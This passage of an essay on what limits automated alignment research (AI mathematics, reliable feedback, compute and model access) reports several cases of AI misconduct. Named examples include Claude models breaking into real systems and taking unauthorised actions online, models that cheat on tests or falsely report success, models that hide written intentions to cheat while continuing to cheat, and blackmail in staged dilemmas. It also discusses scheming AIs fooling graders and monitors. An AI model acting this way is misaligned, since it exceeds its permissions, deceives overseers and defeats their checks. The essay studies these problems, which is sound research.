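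Both Alpöge and Claude contributed ideas. Alpöge wrote that he had been combining two different ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude then made dozens of suggestions that amazed him, and it far outpaced him near the end. Scientific American had earlier reported that an Anthropic team simply prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, but that attempt did not produce a proof. So expert direction seems to have mattered, though Claude may also have improved between the two attempts.

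Other results needed much less direction. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasted Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Earlier in the year, Nature reported that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, had used ChatGPT to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solution's strategy surprised specialists.

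These cases make it hard to argue that AI can supply labour but not ideas. They are also relevant to Soares's serial chunks. Alpöge's timeline for the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks, whereas forecasters had expected the work to take most of another decade. That is some evidence for a large k, although Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and other mathematicians had spent more than a century on the theory he drew on.

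Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many alignment ideas can't be tested so definitively, and experts may disagree about whether one has worked.

A correct proof can also leave people without the understanding they wanted. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein is compiling a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), with the help of several AI systems. In the 265-page draft of 22 November, the main inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that the draft does not prove outright. In alignment, engineers could rely on a proof that their system has some safety property without understanding every step, but a theorist looking for better concepts would gain little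 from the proof until someone had explained it.

### Stating the alignment problem as mathematics

In May 2026, six months before the Riemann proof, Yudhister Kumar argued that progress in AI mathematics favours safety. Kumar expected that by early 2027 an AI would prove well-specified statements more efficiently than almost any human expert. AI's ability to automate AI research was growing more slowly, and Kumar cited forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive at the end of 2028. Between those dates, Kumar reasoned, people's ability to verify and understand what models do could grow faster than the models' capabilities. Mathematical guarantees are becoming much easier to obtain, and they are more valuable if alignment is hard, since existing methods may suffice if it is easy.

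Kumar thought almost nobody was preparing to use this opportunity. By an AI model's estimate, total investment in the relevant organisations was $105 million to $145 million, of which a single programme accounted for $79 million. Kumar thought the work lacked talent and capable institutions more than money.

The Riemann proof makes the first forecast look sound. It is less clear whether stronger mathematics helps safety more than capabilities. The main argument that it does is that companies can improve capabilities without proofs, by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas a safety method may have to work every time. But a better theory of how neural networks learn could also lead to better training methods, and so to more capable models.

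Stating the problem is a bigger difficulty. Before certifying the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities had to confirm that the code proved the right statement. They could do so because the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted its wording. Alignment has no comparable statement. To prove that a model will do what people intend, someone would have to define mathematically what people intend, what the model is doing and which situations the guarantee covers.

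Kumar recognises part of this problem and lists the ability to produce good specifications among the bottlenecks. One critic thinks producing them is nearly the whole problem. The critic argues that there are almost no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much, and that putting a scientific or philosophical question into mathematical form is usually most of the work of answering it. MIRI used to say that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one, and another researcher has since suggested adding that it is more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one.

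Kumar replies that some questions are much closer to mathematical form than others. Breaking a neural network down into circuits, meaning parts that each do an identifiable job, is fairly close. Whether different moral starting points lead to the same conclusions is still far from it. Fast proofs can also help people find better definitions. For example, a theorist might propose a definition of corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. An AI could check within hours whether a system that fits the definition might still disable its off switch, or whether only a system that does nothing can fit it. The theorist could then discard a bad definition that might otherwise have taken months to rule out.

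How much this would save depends on how theorists spend their time. If s is the share of a 25-year chunk that goes into working out the consequences of definitions, and AI does that part k times as fast, the chunk takes

25 × ((1 − s) + s/k) years

Even with unlimited speed, the chunk takes 12.5 years if s is one half and 2.5 years if s is nine tenths. Jacob Hilton, who works on alignment theory, expected superhuman math AI to significantly speed up the field's more mathematical work, which "may still face philosophical hurdles" (*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*). Someone who replied to Hilton had the impression from mathematicians that deciding what to prove holds back even their own field more than proving it does, which would make s fairly small.

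AI can already help to write the statements too. While a mathematician was preparing a survey of alignment for colleagues, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems in eight research agendas, which the mathematician has since put online. This shows that AI can turn questions about alignment into many mathematical problems, but not that solving them would make any AI safer. Another participant in the same discussion warned that problems in this area are often either too vague to attack or too hard to solve, and that it is difficult to make them tractable while keeping them relevant to AI. Proof checkers don't test for that relevance, so researchers need another way to learn whether a definition describes the behaviour they care about.

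## The view that reliable feedback is the scarcest input

Someone who wants a model to write better code can train a new version, give it a few hundred programming problems and count how many of its programs work. The count is quick to get and measures something close to what customers want. Researchers have no comparable measure of whether a powerful model would act against its users, because they are trying to prevent the event that would settle the question. They therefore have to use proxies, such as staged dilemmas, to infer how the model would behave in a real one.

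People who think feedback is the scarcest input expect that more researchers or more compute would mostly produce results that nobody knows how much to trust.

### Work that is unsafe to verify

A member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, wrote in a note for colleagues, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, that some tasks are "unsafe to verify". The direct way to find out whether such work succeeded could itself cause harm. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but if it fails, the patient may die. Testing the drug on cells in a dish endangers nobody but reveals much less. In most fields, researchers can choose a test between these extremes.

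Capabilities research has many intermediate tests. A company could train an AI to make money with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and then by raising the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each version gives more direct feedback and puts more at risk, but a reckless company could probably learn something useful even from the last one before a disaster happened. Vague tasks can also be scored indirectly. Nobody can grade a document on company culture very well, but a company can look at its later profits, and a capabilities researcher can eventually check a hunch against benchmark scores.

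Alignment may have no such middle ground. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then retrain it. Rewarding an AI for alignment research that experts approve of would be a safe substitute, but it would teach the AI to produce research that looks good to experts. The note suggests only that the feedback needed to automate capabilities research is less dangerous to collect, not that automating it is safe.

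Models sometimes misbehave outside a test, which gives researchers very direct feedback. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Five days later the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's own security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its security practices and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its published reports on the models, so its checks had found the right problems, but knowing about them did not prevent the incidents.

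How much such incidents reveal about far stronger models depends on how gradually models change. If each is only a little more capable than the last, failures will probably start small and companies can learn from them. But if a model suddenly became able to hide its intentions, experience with its predecessors would be misleading. Someone who replied to the note pointed out that progress has so far been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between more frequent releases. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model that improves steadily can still become able to fool its examiners, and they might not notice when it does.

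### How people judge different kinds of research

Some alignment research has much better feedback than this. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Research is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a number. Capabilities research has many such numbers, including how accurately a model predicts the next word of internet text. Alignment research has some too, such as how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task.

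Ordinary experimental science takes more judgement. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the proposed explanation fits the other data and what it predicts. Experts in physics or biology still tend to agree, because they can test an explanation with further experiments and reliably check the mathematics. Agreement is harder where such tests are scarce, as in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to the brain, and economics, where they can rarely run controlled experiments.

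By this standard, Carlsmith thinks experimental alignment research is unusually well placed. Researchers can alter a model's training, examine its internals and see the results as fast as computers can run the experiment, often with less compute than capabilities experiments need. In one study he cites, models cheated on tasks and sometimes wrote down their intention to do so. When researchers penalised the written intention, the models hid it but kept cheating. Other researchers can repeat such an experiment and use new data to argue about what it means.

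The remaining category is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's main examples outside alignment are philosophy and speculation about the future, where disagreements often last for generations. Within alignment, he includes early proposals for supervising advanced AI, attempts to define agency, and arguments about which dangers to expect. Not all abstract work is conceptual in this sense, since Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance but physicists could test its predictions. Research can also stop being conceptual in this sense. People discussed deceptive AI in theory for years before models became capable enough for experiments on it.

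Carlsmith worries most about errors in conceptual research, though he doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Philosophers often agree that an argument is good while rejecting its conclusion, so an AI could learn from their judgements of arguments. He is also cautiously optimistic that experimental work can do most of what is needed to build an AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. But even then, someone has to judge from many kinds of evidence whether the AI is safe to use. That judgement is partly conceptual, so the field could lack a reliable way to check it even if the experiments were excellent.

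### Good scores that do not carry over

In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" but notes that benchmarks and automated audits can quantify common failures such as deception. A model with none of the failures they measure may still have others.

In the blackmail project, the gains from training on near-copies of the test did not carry over to the audits. Something similar happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial dilemmas of this kind before releasing it. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which never trained on such dilemmas. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same kind of test, so the scores barely showed this difference.

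Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test less informative. A model that blackmails a fictional engineer probably has wider problems, which is why the test was useful. After such training, a good score is only weak evidence about those problems, so the company has a model that is hardly safer and a less reliable way to find that out. So the team now tries to keep some tests quite unlike anything in the training data.

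Small changes in a test can also change its results. When the team gave the AI in one dilemma a name other than Claude, the model misbehaved considerably more. In other tests, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Part of the training seems to have tied good behaviour to a character called Claude, which the model does not always play.

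The project is also evidence that feedback can work, because the audits exposed the weaker method. But the audits cover a limited set of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has little reason to make its own methods sound worse than they are.

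Lindsey also describes how one source of feedback, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, is getting weaker. Researchers often look for bad intentions in this reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of neural networks. It now concentrates on research that could help within about 18 months, including ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

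### How AI-made research could mislead people

Poor feedback becomes more dangerous when AI agents do much of the research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of agents, starting with today's, helps to align the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. Before each handover, researchers produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

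Such a plan could fail because the first agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. The paper sets both aside and argues that even without sabotage, the research could look convincing but be wrong, and people could then release a dangerous model believing it is safe.

The argument starts by distinguishing crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have a clear test of success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. People may still judge a fuzzy task well. For example, they can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define exactly what a bus looks like. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which people make consistent errors, which might include deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. An AI that learns such a task from human ratings will learn the raters' mistakes, and reviewers prone to the same mistakes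 will miss them in its work.

Models already make errors of this sort, though most are easy to catch. When developers gave impossible coding tasks to two models that were recent when the paper appeared, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A programmer can discover a cheated test by reading the code, but has no similar record that would reveal a mistaken inference about a future model.

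Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' research errors to be harder to spot than people's. One is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model's work contains 100 errors, reviewers would catch 80 of them, and training eliminates 75 of those 80. The work now has 25 errors and looks far better, but reviewers will catch only five of them and miss the same 20 as before.

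Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later, agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. Because agents can produce so much research, reviewers will be under pressure to hurry, and the connections between results will become harder to trace.

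These reasons are plausible, but they are based on arguments about how models learn. The paper does not measure how often reviewers miss errors in AI-made and human research, though it proposes an experiment that would help. One team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. The problem would grow if agents also began designing the tests, since a flaw in one test would affect all the research that used it to measure improvement.

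### When ten studies are worth little more than one

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if nobody has made a mistake in any of the studies behind it. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. Now suppose that they also share a method that has a 5% chance of being invalid, in which case all of them are wrong together. For n studies, the chance that every one is wrong becomes

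0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ

| Number of studies | Chance that all are wrong, if independent | Chance that all are wrong, with the shared method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

After the third study, more studies using the same method add almost nothing. Someone who treated all ten as independent would understate the risk by a factor of about 500 million. If five of the ten instead used a second method, also with a 5% chance of being invalid but for unrelated reasons, the risk would fall to about 0.25%.

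In Bowkis and colleagues' version, ten papers all assume the same theory, that a model acts out a character it learned in training. Reviewers may notice an assumption like that, but others are harder to see, and some may hold for years and then fail suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at once.

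Safety engineers have tools for this problem, such as Bayesian belief networks, which model how the probability of one claim depends on others. But people can only include the dependencies they know about. An agent could instead select a few key papers to leave fewer dependencies to trace, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

By the same arithmetic, if many studies in the field rely on one method, funding an independent method will reduce the risk of a false conclusion more than funding additional studies that use the same one. Feedback is then the binding constraint in the economist's sense, because more labour would add almost nothing while a new kind of check would still add a lot.

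### Progress with imperfect checks

Other sciences have managed without perfect feedback. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 exposed the mistake. Psychologists correct their mistakes less reliably because their hypotheses are harder to test, and alignment might fall somewhere between physics and psychology.

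Some teams already work on this basis. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving practical problems, measuring progress by results on proxy tasks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) responds to the UK paper by noting that when a failure has a public benchmark, researchers can use it to check whether a fix works instead of relying on a fallible reviewer. That removes one source of error, but someone still has to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing, and a similar test in the blackmail project did not.

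Imperfect checks are probably good enough for most day-to-day research. A team that accepts the wrong explanation for a model's behaviour may lose a few months before another experiment reveals the mistake. Physicists were wrong about the aether for decades, but their error did not risk a catastrophe. Imperfect checks are much less adequate for deciding whether to release a model that could do irreversible damage.

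Commercial pressure should improve some of these checks. Companies want AI to design products, plan business strategy and look for cures for cancer, all of which are hard to grade. Flattery and cheating by AI also hinder capabilities research. So Carlsmith expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating difficult work, and alignment researchers could use the methods they develop.

He finds this only partly reassuring. A company whose training run fails because of an undetected error can usually try again, but it may not get a second chance after releasing a dangerous model because of a faulty safety assessment. A check that misses one in a hundred serious errors might be excellent for business but still not good enough for safety assessments. Companies may also automate capabilities research first, because it has so many metrics to improve, and turn to biology only after AI has become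 much more powerful. By then there might be little time left to apply the new methods to alignment.

Companies might never need better checks if skill on crisp tasks carried over to fuzzy ones. One possible sign of this is that models already write well, although no formula defines good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so models could have learned it from human feedback. The models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks on which human judgement is unreliable.

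### Using easy problems to build better checks

Carlsmith puts more hope in the parts of alignment research that people can already evaluate. If AI agents become good at experimental work, researchers can have them run huge numbers of experiments on methods of checking. For questions with known answers, researchers could have one AI argue for the right answer and another for a wrong one, then see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right one. They could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and test whether physicists from other specialities can use the AI to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and compare ways of helping people find them.

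Other experiments would examine the AI that produced the work. People often rely on this sort of evidence when they can't judge the work directly. For example, a reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask about its writers' reputation and whether other physicists reviewed it. Researchers could train an AI on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still grade. The results would give some indication of how it will do on problems too hard for them to grade.

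Such evidence depends on what the AI can do and what it is trying to do. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi because it is too detailed and consistent for an ordinary suspect to have invented. A superintelligent suspect could invent it easily. Similarly, a scheming AI could do honest work on the problems people can grade and cheat on the rest. The plan therefore needs a separate way to rule out scheming, which is one reason methods for reading a model's internal activity matter so much.

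Even if an AI isn't scheming, a method of checking its work may succeed in one field and fail in another, and the fields most like conceptual alignment research have the fewest agreed answers to test against. Bowkis and colleagues add a related objection to training an AI on easier substitutes. For example, researchers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the AI may become very good at predicting something else.

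They also doubt that current methods can put a large judgement back together after breaking it into small ones. A debate between two AIs can direct a person to the weakest step in an argument, which the person can then check. But a safety assessment consists of many uncertain findings that depend on one another, and someone must still decide how relevant each one is. To reduce the amount people must review, the paper suggests having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that another AI could predict the conclusions of the rest from them.

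Both sides recommend similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues want to test whether non-experts with AI help can supervise work that experts can grade, and whether agents can continue a research project from partway through when its outcome is known but hidden from them. Carlsmith is more confident that such work will lead to adequate checks. If it does, research that is easy to evaluate will have eased the shortage of reliable feedback for other research, which is a good reason to fund it early.

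If feedback is what holds the field back, researchers should make faster progress on problems with good tests than on problems without them. The record so far fits this prediction. Anthropic brought its models' blackmail rate close to zero within about a year, while Bowkis and colleagues report minimal progress, despite considerable effort, on training AI to do fuzzy tasks that people judge badly. But those tasks may be harder for other reasons too, including a shortage of ideas. A better test would be to give researchers a much improved way to check results on one such task and see whether they then made rapid progress.

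Building that kind of check can be expensive. To test whether an AI can forecast events it hasn't read about, researchers must either wait for new events or train a separate model only on older data, which costs far more. They also need to try their methods on the most capable models, and many experiments require retraining those models or examining their internals.

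## The view that compute and access to frontier models are the scarcest inputs

Some of the behaviour that alignment researchers most need to study appears only in the most capable models. If a small model can't plan a deception, experiments on it won't show how a larger model would carry one out. Training methods can also work differently on models of different sizes. A method that Anthropic's AI agents developed on small models failed to carry over to a production model. One AI researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) noted that training on human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

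Research on large models can be very expensive. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team thought that finding every feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet would probably take much more compute than training the model had. People outside the frontier AI companies often can't do such research even if they can pay for it, because the companies don't let outsiders retrain or look inside their best models. On this view, the field already has people and ideas that it can't use for lack of compute and access.

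### Three shortages with different remedies

Alignment researchers may lack compute for experiments, such as retraining a model on 50 different datasets. They may lack compute to run AI agents that read papers and write code. Or they may lack permission to examine or retrain the model they want to study, however much compute they have.

Money can relieve a shortage of either kind of compute. The leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, and cloud companies rent out some of the rest. But few alignment groups can afford much of it. If an advanced chip rents for $3 an hour, a MATS fellow's monthly computing budget can keep three or four running continuously. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a widely used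 AI chip.

AI labour is cheaper than human labour. At the $22 an hour Anthropic reported for its alignment agents, 2,000 hours of work, about a person's working year, costs $44,000. But agents that propose many experiments also increase the need for chips to run those experiments.

AI companies rarely sell outsiders permission to retrain their best models or examine their internals. A grant for more chips lets outsiders do more with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but doesn't give them access to the leading closed models. A funder who thinks access is the main problem would do better to press companies or governments for it than to buy more chips.

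### Whether labour can replace experiments

A shortage of compute matters less if researchers can make up for it by thinking harder about which experiments to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of how easily AI companies can replace compute with labour. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

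Their method uses the way companies respond to prices. When salaries rise relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per employee. It will use much more if compute can easily do the work of people, and hardly any more if it can't. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

ln(research compute per employee) = σ × ln(salary / price of compute) + constant

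with a separate constant for each company. Here σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then changed their definition of the compute input. As the best models grow, researchers may learn less about them from an experiment of a fixed size, so progress may depend on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They measured this number by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers produces no extra progress without more near-frontier experiments.

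The same purchases can support both results. Suppose, as an invented example, that salaries rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 380 times as much compute per employee. They seem very willing to replace people with compute. But if their largest training runs also become 380 times bigger, each employee has the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs 38 times as much relative to a salary. Companies that keep buying as many experiments per employee after such a price rise seem unable to do without those experiments.

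The most serious weakness is in the figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so the data could not show whether companies learned to manage with fewer. The equation for near-frontier experiments also has the training figure on both sides, so it would fit the data closely even if the theory were wrong.

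The other data are rough too. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many salaries are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources, and the sample covers only four companies. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Version of the analysis | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
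| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which would make compute and labour complements. Even then, in the CES formula with equal weights and a σ of 0.89, adding labour could raise output about 300-fold before compute stopped further gains.

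Whitfill and Wu find it plausible that AI could cause explosive progress by improving its own algorithms, without any more chips, if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, explosive progress would require φ, the effect of existing ideas on new ones, to be above 1. They consider this fairly implausible because progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

The two estimates would also lead to opposite advice for alignment. Suppose AI agents increase a team's labour tenfold while its compute stays the same. With equal weights on labour and compute, output rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58. If σ is zero, output doesn't rise, so a funder should pay for experiments on large models.

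Neither estimate necessarily applies to alignment. The method assumes a company can buy whatever mix of people and compute is cheapest. But an alignment team inside a company has to work with the compute its managers give it, and a team outside can't buy near-frontier experiments on closed models at any price. Alignment experiments also often start from a trained model, so they may need far less compute than experiments on how to train a better one.

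### Getting more from each experiment

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, sceptics of rapid AI progress had borrowed values of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If σ were also 0.7 for AI research, even unlimited labour could make the research only about six times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI research is more flexible than manufacturing, for reasons that are also relevant to alignment.

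Researchers can run smaller experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. Forethought points out that algorithmic progress did not slow down, which is hard to explain if, as a sceptic may argue, only near-frontier experiments count.

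Researchers can also choose and design experiments better. With plenty of AI labour, they could check every experiment for subtle mistakes and stop it once the answer is clear. They could also turn to ways of improving AI that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Forethought contrasts this with the weak-link model of research, because if several routes lead to better AI, a shortage of compute on one doesn't block the others.

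Forethought had earlier asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies a similar question, in interviews in March 2024. They were asked to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times as much labour, while compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. Most of them said the main limit would be the time that experiments take to run. They guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, which corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 0.93 in the CES formula with equal weights. So compute would be a constraint, though a much weaker one than a σ of zero implies.

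The five disagreed about how much experiments could improve. One thought people already choose experiments well and noise in the results limits any improvement. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better choices could matter a great deal. One also said that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) uses little compute and is held back more by a lack of talent. A lot of alignment research consists of fine-tuning.

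Experiments on small models are a good substitute for experiments on large ones only when the results carry over. A researcher can measure how well a remedy reduces flattery in a small model and occasionally check that it also works on a larger one. This is much harder for behaviour that small models are too weak to show, such as interfering with their own training. Researchers also need at least some experiments on large models to learn which results carry over.

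Companies can also buy more compute when AI makes their researchers more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had strong reason to do this, and that AI assistance therefore accounts for less than half of the company's recent acceleration. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, one Anthropic researcher reported being limited only by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. If alignment researchers are in the same position, their progress depends on how much of the new compute their company gives them.

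### How much compute companies give to safety

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for alignment in July 2023. As Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the company pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It set up a team for this work under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised share.

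Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the pledged compute would soon have become a small share of the company's total, because the pledge covered only compute secured by 2023. If a company's compute triples every year, 20% of the original amount is less than 1% of the total three years later. With a pledge of a fixed share of future compute, the share would not shrink as the company grew.

By 2026 there was at least one public estimate of how much compute safety work actually used. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposed that laboratories report how they divide their compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and that AI-driven research took about 12%, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI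 Research Compute in July*. These shares exclude the compute that serves customers. According to Gan, one leading company's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% were research and 6% of it went to safety, safety would get about 4% of the company's compute.

One week at one company is weak evidence, and the figure also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model not to cheat on coding tasks makes it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count such work as capabilities research so that companies can't exploit the definition to get around a limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capabilities research than too little. Under such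 a definition, a company could report a much lower safety share without changing its work.

Spending on safety doesn't always pay for research, either. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring may prevent accidents with current models, but it doesn't test how to align future ones. Still, the figure suggests a company will spend heavily on safety when it sees an immediate need.

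An alignment team with a small share of a company's compute may still have enough. In 2024 Leike complained of a shortage at OpenAI, but in April 2026 Anthropic's alignment team called people its bottleneck. A company could show which is scarcer by publishing how many experiments its safety researchers request and how many they postpone or drop because no chips are free.

Extra compute for safety has to come from other uses. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company divides among research, customers and internal needs. In Gan's model, taking compute from customers reduces the services they receive but leaves the pace of capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capabilities research also slows that research. Using compute for safety early is more effective in the model, since knowledge gained early reduces risk for longer. In one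 scenario, doing so lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. But these figures depend on an assumed level of risk and on the assumption that more compute produces more safety knowledge without more researchers. Someone who thinks talent or ideas are scarcer would reject the second assumption.

### Whether companies will use their best AI for alignment

Many plans for aligning very powerful AI rely on using the first human-level AI systems as alignment researchers. One critic doubts that companies will do this, because they already assign most of their human researchers to capabilities. The companies say that competition forces them to, and the critic expects competition to be at least as fierce when a rival is a few months behind in building human-level AI.

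A company could answer that today's models are not very dangerous and that it will change its priorities when they are. The critic would find this easier to believe if companies already put safety before speed when the two conflict. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports doubts within the industry too, from insiders who think it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety.

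Someone who replied to the critic argued that companies may not need to change their priorities. If a company assigns 5% of its research labour to alignment and AI then multiplies all its research labour by 100, alignment gets five times as much labour as the entire company had before. This could be enough if alignment needs relatively little compute, or if researchers can find a solution that keeps working as models grow. The critic thinks it probably won't be enough, because the same AI labour also speeds up capabilities. The critic adds that the claim that alignment needs relatively little compute conflicts with Anthropic's argument that it has to build frontier models to do safety research on them.

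Companies also have commercial reasons to do some of this work. Customers want agents that ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages and make reliable high-stakes decisions. But another participant in the discussion suspected that companies will fund alignment only as far as misalignment visibly interferes with their products. If so, they may neglect failures that would appear only in much more capable models.

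The argument so far omits differences in quality between models. A safety team that gets 5% of a company's agents, but only older ones, has less than 5% of the company's useful AI labour. Settling the dispute would require companies to report how much compute their safety teams use, which models they use, and how soon they get new ones.

### What outsiders may study

Researchers outside an AI company can prompt its closed models and record the answers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune certain models. But to examine a model's internal activity, researchers need its weights, the numbers set during training. To learn how a behaviour arose, they may need versions of the model from different stages of training, and sometimes the training data.

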